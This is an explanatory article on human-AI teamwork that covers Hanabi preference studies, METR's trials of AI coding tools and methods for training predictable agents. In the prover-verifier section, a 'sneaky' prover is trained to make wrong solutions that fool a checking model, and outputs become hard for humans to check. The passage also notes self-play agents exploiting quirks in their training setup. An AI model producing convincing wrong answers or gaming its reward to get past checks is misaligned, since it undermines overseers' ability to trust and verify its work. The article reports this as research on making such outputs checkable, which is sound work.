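People who prefer a partner that doesn't raise the team score may be judging it by something the score leaves out. Scores and ratings can also disagree because the score comes from too few games to show a real difference between partners, or because the rating depends on how and when researchers ask for it.

### What gap could 29 Hanabi players have missed?

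Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in score between SmartBot and Other-Play, but Hanabi scores vary so much from game to game that luck could have hidden a real difference.

The paper gives enough detail for a rough estimate of how large that gap could have been. For each participant, take the difference between their total over three games with one agent and their total with the other. Among the 29 people, the fifth largest difference was 28 points and the tenth largest 17. If the differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, these figures would imply a standard deviation of 18 to 20 points, or roughly 6.5 points per game. The average difference across 29 people would then have a standard error, which is its typical chance deviation from the true value, of

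6.5 / √29 ≈ 1.2 points per game.

With the usual 5% threshold for significance, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2.9 standard errors, which here is 3.5 points per game. That is more than the 3.2 points by which the highest-level off-belief agents beat the lowest-level ones when each played with copies of itself. A real gap of one point would have reached significance only about one time in eight.

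This estimate may be too pessimistic. Practice raised scores in the second set of games, which widened the differences between each person's totals, but the researchers' statistical model accounted for practice. If that adjustment cut the spread from 6.5 points to 4, the study could have detected a gap of about 2.2 points between the agents, but it could easily have missed a gap of one point. Participants may therefore have preferred SmartBot partly because it helped them score, or they may have preferred it even though Other-Play was the better partner.

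Researchers need an equivalence test to show that two agents are about equally good. They first decide which gaps are too small to matter, for example those under one point per game. They then test whether the data rule out a lead of one point or more for either agent. To pass, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely between −1 and +1.

With 29 people and a standard error of 1.2, that interval extends about two points on either side of the observed gap. Even if the two averages had been identical, the study could not have shown that the agents were equal to within a point. If the agents really are equal, a study with an 80% chance of showing it needs about

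(1.645 + 1.282)² × 6.5² / 1² ≈ 360 people.

The first number in the brackets sets a 5% limit on the risk of wrongly declaring the agents equal, and the second gives the 80% chance of success. If researchers were willing to ignore gaps of up to two points, about 90 people would be enough.

More games per person would also help, because good and bad decks would average out, but Siu and colleagues' sessions already took up to two and a half hours. Researchers could also control the decks. Hu and colleagues used only two in their test with people, but Siu and colleagues avoided doing so because two decks cover so little of the game. Researchers could instead use many decks and have a different person play each deck once with each agent.

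### What goes into a rating

Siu and colleagues took most of their questionnaire statements from a collection by the roboticist Guy Hoffman. He studies fluency, which he defines as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities" in a well-synchronised team. People are asked whether they agree, for example, that the human and robot worked fluently together, that the robot was trustworthy, and that it was unintelligent. Agreeing with the last of these lowers the robot's rating.

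Researchers often add up the answers to several such statements, because a single answer is noisy. One person may take "trust" to mean honesty and another may take it to mean skill. If the answers to k statements have an average correlation of r with one another, the reliability of their total is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where 1 would mean that the total contains no such noise. With r = 0.5, a single statement has a reliability of 0.5, three have 0.75 and fourteen have 0.93. The fourteen-statement scale of cooperativity in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* reached 0.92 to 0.95 in Hanabi. Siu and colleagues measured trust with one statement after each game, so they could have missed a modest difference between the agents.

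Adding statements together doesn't always give a reliable measure. *Measuring Successful Cooperation* also has three statements about the person's own contribution and support, and their combined reliability in Hanabi was only 0.37 to 0.50. This is a problem for testing whether people reject a partner because it makes them feel useless.

A reliable total can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Ratings of how cooperative a partner seemed correlated with ratings of its competence at 0.84 when the partner was human, 0.76 when it was the rule-based agent and 0.67 when it was the learned one. People may regard skill as part of cooperation, or they may give a partner they like high marks for everything.

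Some ratings barely respond to changes that researchers expect to matter. In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, people watched videos in which the researchers varied the timing of a human's and a robot's actions. On most subjective measures of fluency, the viewers' ratings did not differ. The viewers were not working with the robot themselves, so they may have cared less about a delay than a teammate would.

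Researchers can ask people to choose between two partners instead of rating each one. A choice can reveal a small preference, but it can also make that preference look large, because it doesn't record how strong the preference is. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people used two versions of an AI adviser and rated their trust in them at 3.68 and 3.44 out of 5 on average. When they had to say which they trusted more, 65% chose the version with the higher average.

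The order in which people meet partners affects both scores and ratings. Even if researchers vary the order to balance out practice, a mediocre partner may still look better right after a bad one. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation*, students always played with both AI agents in the same session, so the rule-based agent may have benefited from the contrast with a learned agent that the researchers expected to play badly. Comparing only the ratings of each person's first partner would avoid this but discard much of the data.

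Most sessions are also short. *Measuring Successful Cooperation* distinguishes how cooperative a partner seems in one task from the sense of being a team, which builds up over many tasks. Its participants played two games with each partner, so a sense of being a team could only begin to form.

In a short session, one bad event can dominate the rating. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while they used the adviser. Errors damaged trust less when people thought they were reasonable for an AI to make, and much more when they seemed inconsistent with the AI's other errors. One participant couldn't see why an AI that had recognised other desserts had failed on this one. If a Hanabi partner makes one baffling discard in three games, the player has little time to see whether it was typical.

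### Trust, reliance and choosing a partner again

People can say they trust a partner, act on what it tells them, or choose to work with it again, but these don't always go together. A Hanabi player may distrust a partner's hints but act on them because they have no other information. Someone may rely on a partner throughout a game and never want to play with it again.

Buçinca and colleagues compared what people said about an AI adviser with how well they used it. Participants looked at 24 pictures of meals and decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. As an explanation, it showed four photographs of meals it classed as similar for half the pictures, and listed the main ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

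| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Share who preferred this version | 63% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

As in the first Hanabi study, people clearly preferred one version, although overall performance did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people caught the error significantly more often with the version they liked less, so the preferred version is worse when errors have serious consequences.

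People trusted the ingredient list more than the similar meals and also agreed with the AI more when they saw the list, but most of the extra agreement was with bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people agreed with it 52% of the time with the ingredient list and 37% with the similar meals. These are also their error rates on those questions, because each question had only two possible answers. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the list took too much effort to check, so people accepted the recommendation.

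Ratings can be even more misleading. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when given misleading explanations as when given truthful ones that revealed the bias.

Another part of the study complicates any attempt to measure predictability directly. A separate group of 183 people saw the same meals and explanations, along with the true fat content, and had to predict what the AI would decide. Their preferences were the reverse of the first group's. They trusted the AI more with the similar meals, and 62% preferred that version. They predicted 64% of its decisions correctly with both versions. Both experiments gave the same main results when repeated.

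This is likely because people who have to predict an AI must pay attention to it, while people doing a job can ignore its explanations. Eight of the 11 people who thought aloud also preferred the similar meals, even though they were doing the actual job. So asking Hanabi players to predict their partner's next move would show how predictable the partner is, but might also change which partner they like.

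### Do people usually prefer what works better?

Software designers were debating how preference relates to performance long before anyone studied AI teammates. In 1994, Nielsen and Levy's *Measuring usability* distinguished how much users like a system from how well they can use it, and found that performance predicted preference in about three-quarters of the cases examined. A year later, Andre and Wickens collected exceptions in *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them*. Their examples show that people can prefer a design that serves them worse, though they don't show how often this happens.

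Other researchers have found a weaker link. In *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, Kissel (1995) found that the two kinds of measure were only weakly related, and that the relationship depended on users' computer experience. Frøkjær and colleagues later found no correlation between users' satisfaction and either the quality of their results or their efficiency.

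The results from both games are consistent with this research. The Overcooked studies, in which the highest-scoring agent usually got the best ratings, resemble most of Nielsen and Levy's cases. The larger Hanabi study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, found a weak link between scores and ratings, as Kissel did. Experience affected ratings in Hanabi too, where experts rated Other-Play much lower than novices did.

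### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

People can also misjudge how well they are doing, and so may choose the worse option while trying to get the best result. The clearest evidence comes from software development, where the AI is a tool that developers operate rather than a teammate in a game.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with the AI tools of early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with the language models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

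The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Because the developers thought AI had made them faster, the trial doesn't show that they would have given up speed for a tool they enjoyed.

These tools are now well out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks both estimates probably understate the benefit.

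The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although METR offered $50 an hour for tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. The lower pay probably contributed, since the first trial offered $150 an hour.

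METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Other methods have problems too. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven METR staff finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. The paper calls this a soft upper bound, because time saved on the tasks people give to an AI is not the same as extra value produced.

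A developer who turns down paid work to avoid coding without AI shows a stronger preference than one who just states one on a questionnaire. But the refusal doesn't prove that AI makes them faster, since the developers in the first trial were wrong about whether it did. Such refusals can also distort a performance measure, because the people who value AI most drop out of the comparison.

Time per task may also miss some of what people gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, separately from how much faster they worked. The answers can differ if AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use it to build an interactive data dashboard that would otherwise have taken too long to be worth making. Similarly, a Hanabi player may value something about a partner that the score doesn't measure, such as a game they can follow.

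### How to measure what people would give up

To test whether people would accept a lower score for a partner they like, a lower score must mean a smaller reward. In the first Hanabi study, the only reward for scoring well was a $50 prize for the top scorer. That averaged $1.72 for each of the 29 people, and an extra point hardly changed most players' chance of winning it. McDonald and Gonzalez came closer by letting people choose an Overcooked partner for a final round that affected their bonus, but they didn't tell people which partner settings scored best.

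A better experiment would start with two partners whose scores with people differ by a known amount. For example, teams might average 16 points a game with partner A and 18 with partner B. If scores varied as much as they did in the 2021 study, researchers would need about 85 people, each playing three games with each partner, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

New participants would then play with both partners in random order and choose one for six more games, at 50 cents a point. Choosing A would cost them an average of

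6 × 2 × $0.50 = $6.

Half of the participants would see both partners' average scores before choosing. If many people chose A without this information but few did with it, most of those who chose A without it had misjudged which partner scored better. Those who chose A after seeing the averages would know roughly how many points they were giving up.

The researchers could measure how many points people would give up to play with A by adding bonus points to one partner's games. Each person would say which partner they'd choose if B led by zero, one, two, three or four points a game. The computer would then pick one of these leads at random and apply the person's choice, so nobody would gain by giving a false answer. Someone who chose A when B led by two points, but B when it led by three, would give up between two and three points a game to play with A. The two partners' scores should vary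 by about the same amount, because if A's varied less, some people might choose A for the steadier income.

The computer should also overrule a random fifth of the choices. Otherwise, the later scores with each partner would come only from people who wanted to play with it, which is the problem that spoiled METR's second trial. Researchers should ask people what the partner will do next only after they have chosen, or ask a separate group, since predicting an AI can change how people feel about it.

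After the six games, everyone would choose again. Some who had picked A might have enough practice to try B, and some who had picked B for the money might decide the extra points weren't worth it.

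## How can an agent be trained to be predictable, and what does it cost?

Reinforcement learning normally rewards an agent only for the task, so nothing in training pushes it to be predictable. Developers can change that by subtracting a penalty:

objective = expected task reward − λ × unpredictability penalty.

The weight λ sets how many points a given amount of predictability is worth. If λ is zero, the agent is trained only to earn points on the task. If it is very high, the agent keeps the penalty low even if that earns few points.

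Some methods don't use a penalty. For example, off-belief learning fixes how an agent interprets hints, and behaviour shaping lets people choose an agent's settings. A penalty can target a single habit, such as the dominated moves that *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* linked to low ratings. But most researchers have penalised something broader, such as moves that people rarely make, randomness, or departures from an expected plan.

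### Staying close to human play

People already have some idea of what another person would do. An agent that plays as people do should therefore be easier for them to predict, even in their first game together. To train one, researchers first fit a network to recorded human play. This imitator, which they call the anchor policy, τ, estimates how likely a person is to take each action. They then penalise the agent's policy, π, for differing from it. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

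D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a)).

The divergence is zero if the agent chooses every action as often as people do, and it grows when the agent often does what people rarely do. Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. An agent that always chooses A has a divergence of log(1/0.9) = 0.11, using natural logarithms, while one that always chooses B has a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

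Now let Q(a) be the expected task reward from action a. Training looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π ‖ τ).

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(a) must therefore be the same for every action:

Q(a) − λ log(π(a) / τ(a)) − λ = constant.

Rearranging this gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ),

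where ∝ means "is proportional to". The policy starts from the human probabilities and shifts them towards actions that earn more, and a smaller λ makes the shift larger.

Suppose move A is worth 10 points, move B is worth 11, and people choose A 90% of the time, for an average of 10.1 points. With λ = 1, the odds of the agent picking B over A are (0.1/0.9) × e¹, about 0.3 to 1, so it picks B 23% of the time and averages 10.23 points. With λ = 0.25, the odds are (0.1/0.9) × e⁴, about 6 to 1, so it picks B 86% of the time and averages 10.86. A partner who always expects the usual human move, A, would be right about the first agent 77% of the time and about the second only 14%.

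An agent can also avoid this mixing by always taking the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a). In the example, it always chooses A if λ is above about 0.46 and B if λ is lower. This version tends to work better in fully cooperative games, where there is no opponent to exploit a predictable agent.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents piKL, a method that applies the penalty to search, in which a program looks ahead before each move. Adding search to the strongest imitator raised its accuracy at predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3% in chess and from 57.8% to 58.5% in Go. In both games, search with well-chosen settings also beat the imitator in more than 85% of games. Some planning made the programs both stronger and more human-like because good players plan ahead, which an imitator without search does poorly.

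Jacob and colleagues found something similar in a version of Diplomacy without conversation. In this board game, seven players compete for territory but often need one another's support. With λ = 0.1, their agent predicted human moves about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. The agent earned these scores against imitators, not people.

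### Tests with Diplomacy and Hanabi players

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) entered agents trained with this kind of penalty in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one AI and six anonymous human players. Two versions of the new agent had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. An earlier agent trained without human data had done very well with copies of itself but badly with human-like players.

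In planning, the tournament agents allowed for players who stay close to human habits, but they gave those habits little weight (a low λ) in their own play. That makes sense if the main aim is to predict people rather than to be predictable to them. Diplomacy is also largely competitive, so a high score there doesn't show that people would want the agent as a teammate.

Hanabi is a better test of that. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an imitator on about 235,000 games from an online platform. They used piKL to create stronger players that still resembled people, then trained an agent to score well with those players while penalising it for unusual moves. During play, the agent also searched ahead to avoid serious mistakes. The comparison agent trained with the original imitator, without the penalty.

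In the first experiment, 56 people of varied experience each played one game with each of three partners. They averaged 14.5 points with a human expert they didn't know, 16.7 with the comparison agent and 17.2 with the piKL agent. The standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the piKL agent's 0.5-point lead over the comparison agent is too small to show that it was better, and even its lead over the human experts could be due to chance.

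The 14 self-described experts scored higher with another expert (23.1 points) than with the piKL agent (19.3). Serious players share well-known sets of conventions, and many play on sites other than the one that supplied the training data. An agent that imitates the general population may therefore confuse experts, who have the firmest expectations.

In the second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents and earning 60 cents a point. They averaged 22.2 points with the piKL agent and 21.2 with the comparison agent (p = 0.097). They reached a perfect score in 32% of games with the piKL agent and 23% with the other (p = 0.058). These results suggest that the penalty didn't lower the team's scores, but they don't isolate its effect, because the piKL agent also had better training partners and searched during play. Hu and colleagues report scores but no ratings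 from the players, so it is unclear whether people found the piKL agent easier to predict.

The weight has to be large enough to matter. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with several weights, the agents' play moved far from recorded human play during training at weights of 0 and 0.01, but ended up moving closer at the higher weights.

### Half an hour of human driving

Few tasks have hundreds of thousands of recorded games to learn from, but recent work on driving suggests that an anchor may need far less data. In self-play, a simulated car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) added a KL penalty for deviating from a policy that imitates human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) used a large pretrained model of human traffic as the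 anchor.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of human driving data used to train the anchor from ten minutes to 30 hours. Their agents practised in simulation for the equivalent of about 63 years. They then put each agent into recorded traffic scenes.

| Human driving data | Drives completed safely | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
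|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With half an hour of data, the penalty cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds without reducing the share of drives completed safely, but the car left the road more often. With only ten minutes of data, the agent completed fewer drives, probably because so little driving is a poor reference for the penalty. In one scene, the agent without a penalty drove through narrow gaps, while the penalised one waited for others to pass.

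The other cars followed their recorded paths and could not react, so the test shows whether the agent fitted in with what human drivers had done, not whether a driver could have predicted what the agent would do. Cornelisse and colleagues also reversed the order of the two policies in the penalty, using D(τ ‖ π), which grows when the agent rarely takes actions that people often take. Jacob and colleagues had used both orders and didn't think the choice was critical.

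### Less randomness, or simpler habits

An agent can also be regular without resembling a person. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, penalised uncertainty about what happens next. If P(y | x) is the probability that state y follows state x, the entropy rate is

h = the average over time of −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x),

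and training maximises the task reward minus k × h, where k plays the part of λ. The entropy rate takes the current situation into account, which the action entropy in the larger Hanabi study did not.

In practice, Jarne Ornia and colleagues penalised a simpler quantity, the uncertainty about what happens next once an observer knows both the state and the agent's action. This leaves out randomness in how the agent chooses its actions. The penalty mainly steers the agent away from situations where the rest of the world is hard to predict. They proved that if a policy makes no random choices and minimises this quantity, it also minimises the full entropy rate.

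On a simulated highway, the agent with the heaviest penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking. Its drives lasted longer, so it averaged 20.9 points a drive, compared with 18.9 for the same algorithm without the penalty. But it scored about 0.71 points per time step instead of 0.77, roughly 9% less.

At a roundabout, the agent instead responded to the penalty by learning to drive through at a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty and leaving was the quickest way to reduce it. This might not reassure a driver waiting to enter. Jarne Ornia and colleagues define an agent as predictable if standard statistical methods can forecast its next state from its past ones, and they ran no tests with people.

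Policy compression is a related idea. According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) limited how many bits of information an agent could use, which led to simpler policies. In its most basic form, the penalty is the mutual information between what the agent observes, O, and what it does, A:

I(O; A) = H(A) − H(A | O).

H(A) is the entropy of the agent's actions, and H(A | O) is the entropy that remains once the observation is known. The difference between them is 1.52 − 0 = 1.52 bits for the invented Hanabi agent whose three rules determine whether it plays, hints or discards, and 1.58 − 1.58 = 0 bits for the agent that chose among those moves at random. A compression penalty alone would therefore favour the random agent, because its moves don't depend on the observation. Compression encourages an agent to ignore details, which can make its habits easier to learn,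 but something else has to stop it from acting at random.

### Following a stated instruction

In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) used a short instruction instead of recordings of human play. In their first game, one player sees which of five balls are worth a point and calls out numbers, and a blindfolded partner picks up balls or quits. Ordinary training produced arbitrary codes that worked perfectly between copies of the same agent. When they told the partner to "select the same number", it learned the obvious code in all ten training runs.

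For Hanabi, they wrote two instructions. One told the agent to play the cards that its partner pointed out by colour, and the other did the same for numbers. The language model GPT-3.5 read the instruction and the partner's last move, then answered whether the agent should take each kind of action. These answers provided a rough anchor policy p, and the agent learned to take the action with the highest

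Q(a) + λ log p(a).

The researchers didn't give GPT-3.5 the rules of Hanabi or the state of the table. Its answers only nudged the agent towards one convention, and the agent learned the rest of its play through reinforcement learning. Agents trained this way scored slightly lower when playing with copies of themselves, averaging 23.8 and 23.9 points, compared with 24.0 for the same algorithm without an instruction.

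Ten people then played one game with each of three agents: the ordinary agent, one trained with the colour instruction, and one trained with the number instruction. Each person saw only one of the two instructions.

| Agent | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Trained with an instruction that the person didn't see | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Trained with an instruction that the person saw | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

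The instruction helped mainly by preventing lost games, which counted as zero. The four games that people completed without seeing the instruction averaged 19.5 points, close to the 20.8 average for the nine completed after seeing it. Ten people is a small sample, but the gap between the overall averages of 7.8 and 18.7 is nearly three standard errors.

This is the clearest example of an agent that is consistent but still confuses people. The agents consistently used one type of hint to mean "play this card", but people who didn't know the convention did no better with them than with the ordinary agent. After reading the instruction, people rated agents with the same policies as more predictable, easier to understand and more trustworthy. HatBot, the rule-based agent that encodes a sum as a hint, is a more extreme case. It is already deterministic, so an entropy penalty could not make its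 hints any clearer to a newcomer.

People might also have done better with the ordinary agent if someone had described its habits to them, so the experiment doesn't show that they needed an agent trained to follow an instruction. The description would have been longer than the instruction, because the ordinary agent used both colours and numbers to mark playable cards. Training with an instruction at least ensures that a short description exists.

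### Planning what a person expects

A robot's plan can surprise people because the robot knows something they don't. Explicable planning deals with this by comparing the robot's plan with the one a person expects. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) describes a planner that reaches the goal while keeping down both the cost of the plan and its distance from the expected plan. As a single objective, the planner minimises

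cost of the plan + λ × distance from the expected plan.

For example, the distance could be the number of actions that differ. Suppose a hospital robot can reach a ward in six minutes by a service lift or in ten by the main corridor. A nurse who doesn't know about the lift expects it to use the corridor, and the lift route contains eight actions that aren't in the expected plan. If λ is the weight on the distance, the lift scores 6 + 8λ and the corridor scores 10. The robot picks the lower score, so it takes the corridor if λ is above 0.5. The trip then takes four minutes longer than it would by the lift.

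*Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) requires the robot's plan to work in its own model of the task, even if it is no longer the best plan there, and to look close to the best plan in the person's model. If the corridor is closed, the robot can't use it, whatever the value of λ. But it could tell the nurse about the closure, which would change what the nurse expects.

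The planner therefore needs a model of what the person believes. Developers can supply this model if they know it, or the system can learn from people which plans seem to fit which goals. Even with a perfect model, finding a plan the person would expect is hard. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) explains that each added action can bring a plan closer to what the person expects or take it further away. A planner can't discard a partial plan just because it looks odd, since the remaining steps may make the whole plan match the person's expectations.

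### Updates without new mistakes

People's forecasts can also go wrong because the AI has changed. In the Marvin experiments, workers earned money by learning which objects the AI got wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues also tested the effect of updating such an AI. After a compatible update, the AI made no new kinds of mistakes. If it had been wrong about blue squares, for instance, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. After an incompatible update, it was more accurate overall but made mistakes on objects it used to get right.

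Compatible updates improved teams' results, but incompatible ones left teams worse off than no update because workers had to relearn when to trust the AI.

The compatibility score is the share of the old system's correct answers that the new system also gets right. Suppose the old system gets 80 of 100 objects right and the new one gets 90 right. If the 90 include all of the original 80, the score is 1. If they include only 72 of them, the score is 72/80 = 0.9, and the update has introduced eight new mistakes.

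With Marvin's payments, a worker who accepts exactly the 80 correct recommendations earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. After the incompatible update, the AI is more accurate, but a worker who keeps accepting the same 80 earns half as much, 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents. After the compatible update, the worker still earns 320 cents, and can earn 360 after learning about the other ten objects.

To discourage new mistakes, Bansal and colleagues add a term to the loss that training minimises:

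loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old system got right.

The second term penalizes an error more if it is new. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) illustrates this with a doctor who mainly examines moles on the face. An update trained with this term is somewhat less accurate overall but makes fewer new mistakes, so the doctor is more likely to keep trusting the system. A version tailored to this doctor would give most weight to new mistakes on facial moles.

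This loss makes the AI predictable only to people who have used the earlier version. New users don't benefit from compatibility with that version, and may get a less accurate system because of it.

### Answers that people can check

A person who can't foresee an AI's answer may still be able to check it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to solve school mathematics problems in ways that are easy to check. They call this ease of checking "legibility", but it differs from the legibility of a robot's movement, which lets people infer the robot's goal.

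OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that when researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, its written solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human evaluators, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a model with less of this training.

The prover-verifier game adds a much smaller model, the verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model, the prover, plays two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" one for incorrect solutions that do. If V is the verifier's score for a solution, measured relative to the average for that problem, the reward is

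- V, if V is positive and the answer fits the role
- −V, if V is positive and the answer doesn't fit the role
- −1, if V is zero or negative.

The researchers then add the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training examples, so the same trick is less likely to work in the next round. The verifier can't be too small or too large. Training became unstable when the verifier had about a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions stayed hard to read.

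By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions just as well as they could check the original model's, and its answers were much more accurate. But its accuracy had improved only half as much as that of the model trained purely for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

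Kim and Lee largely avoided this loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. They trained one, the solver, only to get the right answer. The other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check. It loses reward for changing the solver's answer or for making a wrong answer convincing. In their tests, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, the solver with a translator 56.9%, and a model trained in the ordinary game 22.3%.

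So the loss may come mostly from asking one piece of text both to find the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee say another possible cause is that the model couldn't reason before writing its proof in the ordinary game. They used small, older models and did not test whether people could check the translations. A translation also needn't describe how the solver found its answer. It can help a person judge whether the answer is right without helping them predict what the solver will do next.

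### Predictable to whom?

The methods differ in who benefits as much as in what they cost.

| Method | What becomes easier to foresee or judge | For whom | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human anchor | The next action | People who act like those in the data | From 30 minutes of driving to 235,000 Hanabi games | No clear loss of score; more driving off the road |
| Low entropy rate | The next state | An observer with records of past behaviour | No human data | About 9% fewer points per step on the highway |
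| Stated instruction | What a hint means | People who have read the instruction | An instruction and a language model | At most 0.2 points in self-play |
| Explicable planning | The route to a goal | A person whose beliefs the planner can model | A model of those beliefs | Longer or costlier plans |
| Compatible updates | When the AI is right | Existing users | The old system's answers | Some overall accuracy |
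| Prover-verifier game | Whether an answer is correct | People with little time to check | Problems with known answers | 60% accuracy instead of 80%; almost nothing with a separate translator |

The tests of human anchors in Hanabi and Diplomacy, of instructions, of updates and of checkable answers all involved people, but they mostly measured scores or accuracy. Hu and Sadigh also asked people how predictable they found the agent, though they didn't ask them to predict its moves.

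### When a penalty raises the team score

A penalty cannot raise the score that training maximises. It can still raise the agent's score with a human partner, because training often measures the task reward with a partner that behaves differently from the human.

Suppose that in the earlier example, action B is worth 11 points if the partner understands it and 4 if they don't. In training, the partner is a copy of the agent and always understands B, so B earns 11 points. With a person who understands it 80% of the time, B averages 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 4 = 9.6 points, less than the 10 for A. Without a penalty, the agent always chooses B, so the human-AI team averages 9.6. A penalty with λ = 0.25 raises the average to 9.66, and λ = 1 raises it to 9.91. If the person understood B more than about 86% of the time, the penalty would lower the team's average instead.

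An agent trained with an accurate model of its partner would value B at 9.6, which would solve the problem directly. But models of people are never fully accurate, and an agent can learn to exploit their quirks. The comparison agent in the 2022 Hanabi experiments averaged 23.2 points with the imitator it had trained with, but 21.2 with human experts and 16.7 with the more varied group. A penalty for unusual moves limits how far an agent can exploit an imperfect model.

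A small penalty can also determine which of several equally good conventions an agent adopts. Pointing out playable cards by colour works about as well as by number, so Hu and Sadigh could train their agents to do either with almost no loss in score. People benefited when they knew which convention the agent used.

Heavier penalties lower the agent's score more, because people's habits include their mistakes. Hu and colleagues' human-like Hanabi players averaged 22.7 points with copies of themselves at λ = 1 and 21.8 at λ = 10, while the plain imitator averaged 19.7. The best λ depends on how often real partners misunderstand the agent. Self-play scores reflect the points lost to the penalty but not the misunderstandings it prevents, so developers who use them to choose λ will tend to set it too low.

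## Should an AI teammate be trained for approval or for results?

A predictability penalty gives up some of an agent's reward to make the agent easier to work with. Developers could go further and train the agent directly on people's ratings, or ignore ratings and train it only for the team score.

The argument for training for results is that most teams exist to achieve something, and people can misjudge which actions will achieve it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought its 37th move was a blunder, and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A program trained for those players' approval during the game would have learned to avoid such moves. People can also misjudge their own results, like the developers who wrongly thought AI had sped them up.

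One argument for training for approval is that people may stop using a partner they dislike, however good it is. Mayer and colleagues argue that whether people adopt collaborative AI will depend on whether they accept it. Their evidence is indirect, because the people who rejected the target-stealing agent had to choose between two partners and couldn't play alone. In one of the Coins experiments, people could play alone, and they were more likely to leave a partner they found cold.

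The experience of working together may also matter in itself. McDonald and Gonzalez point out that all-AI teams already outperform people at many tasks. When little is at stake, the main reason to include a person may be that they want to take part. Someone who plays Hanabi for fun loses little if choosing a partner they enjoy lowers their average score from 18 points to 16.

### When people use the weaker partner more

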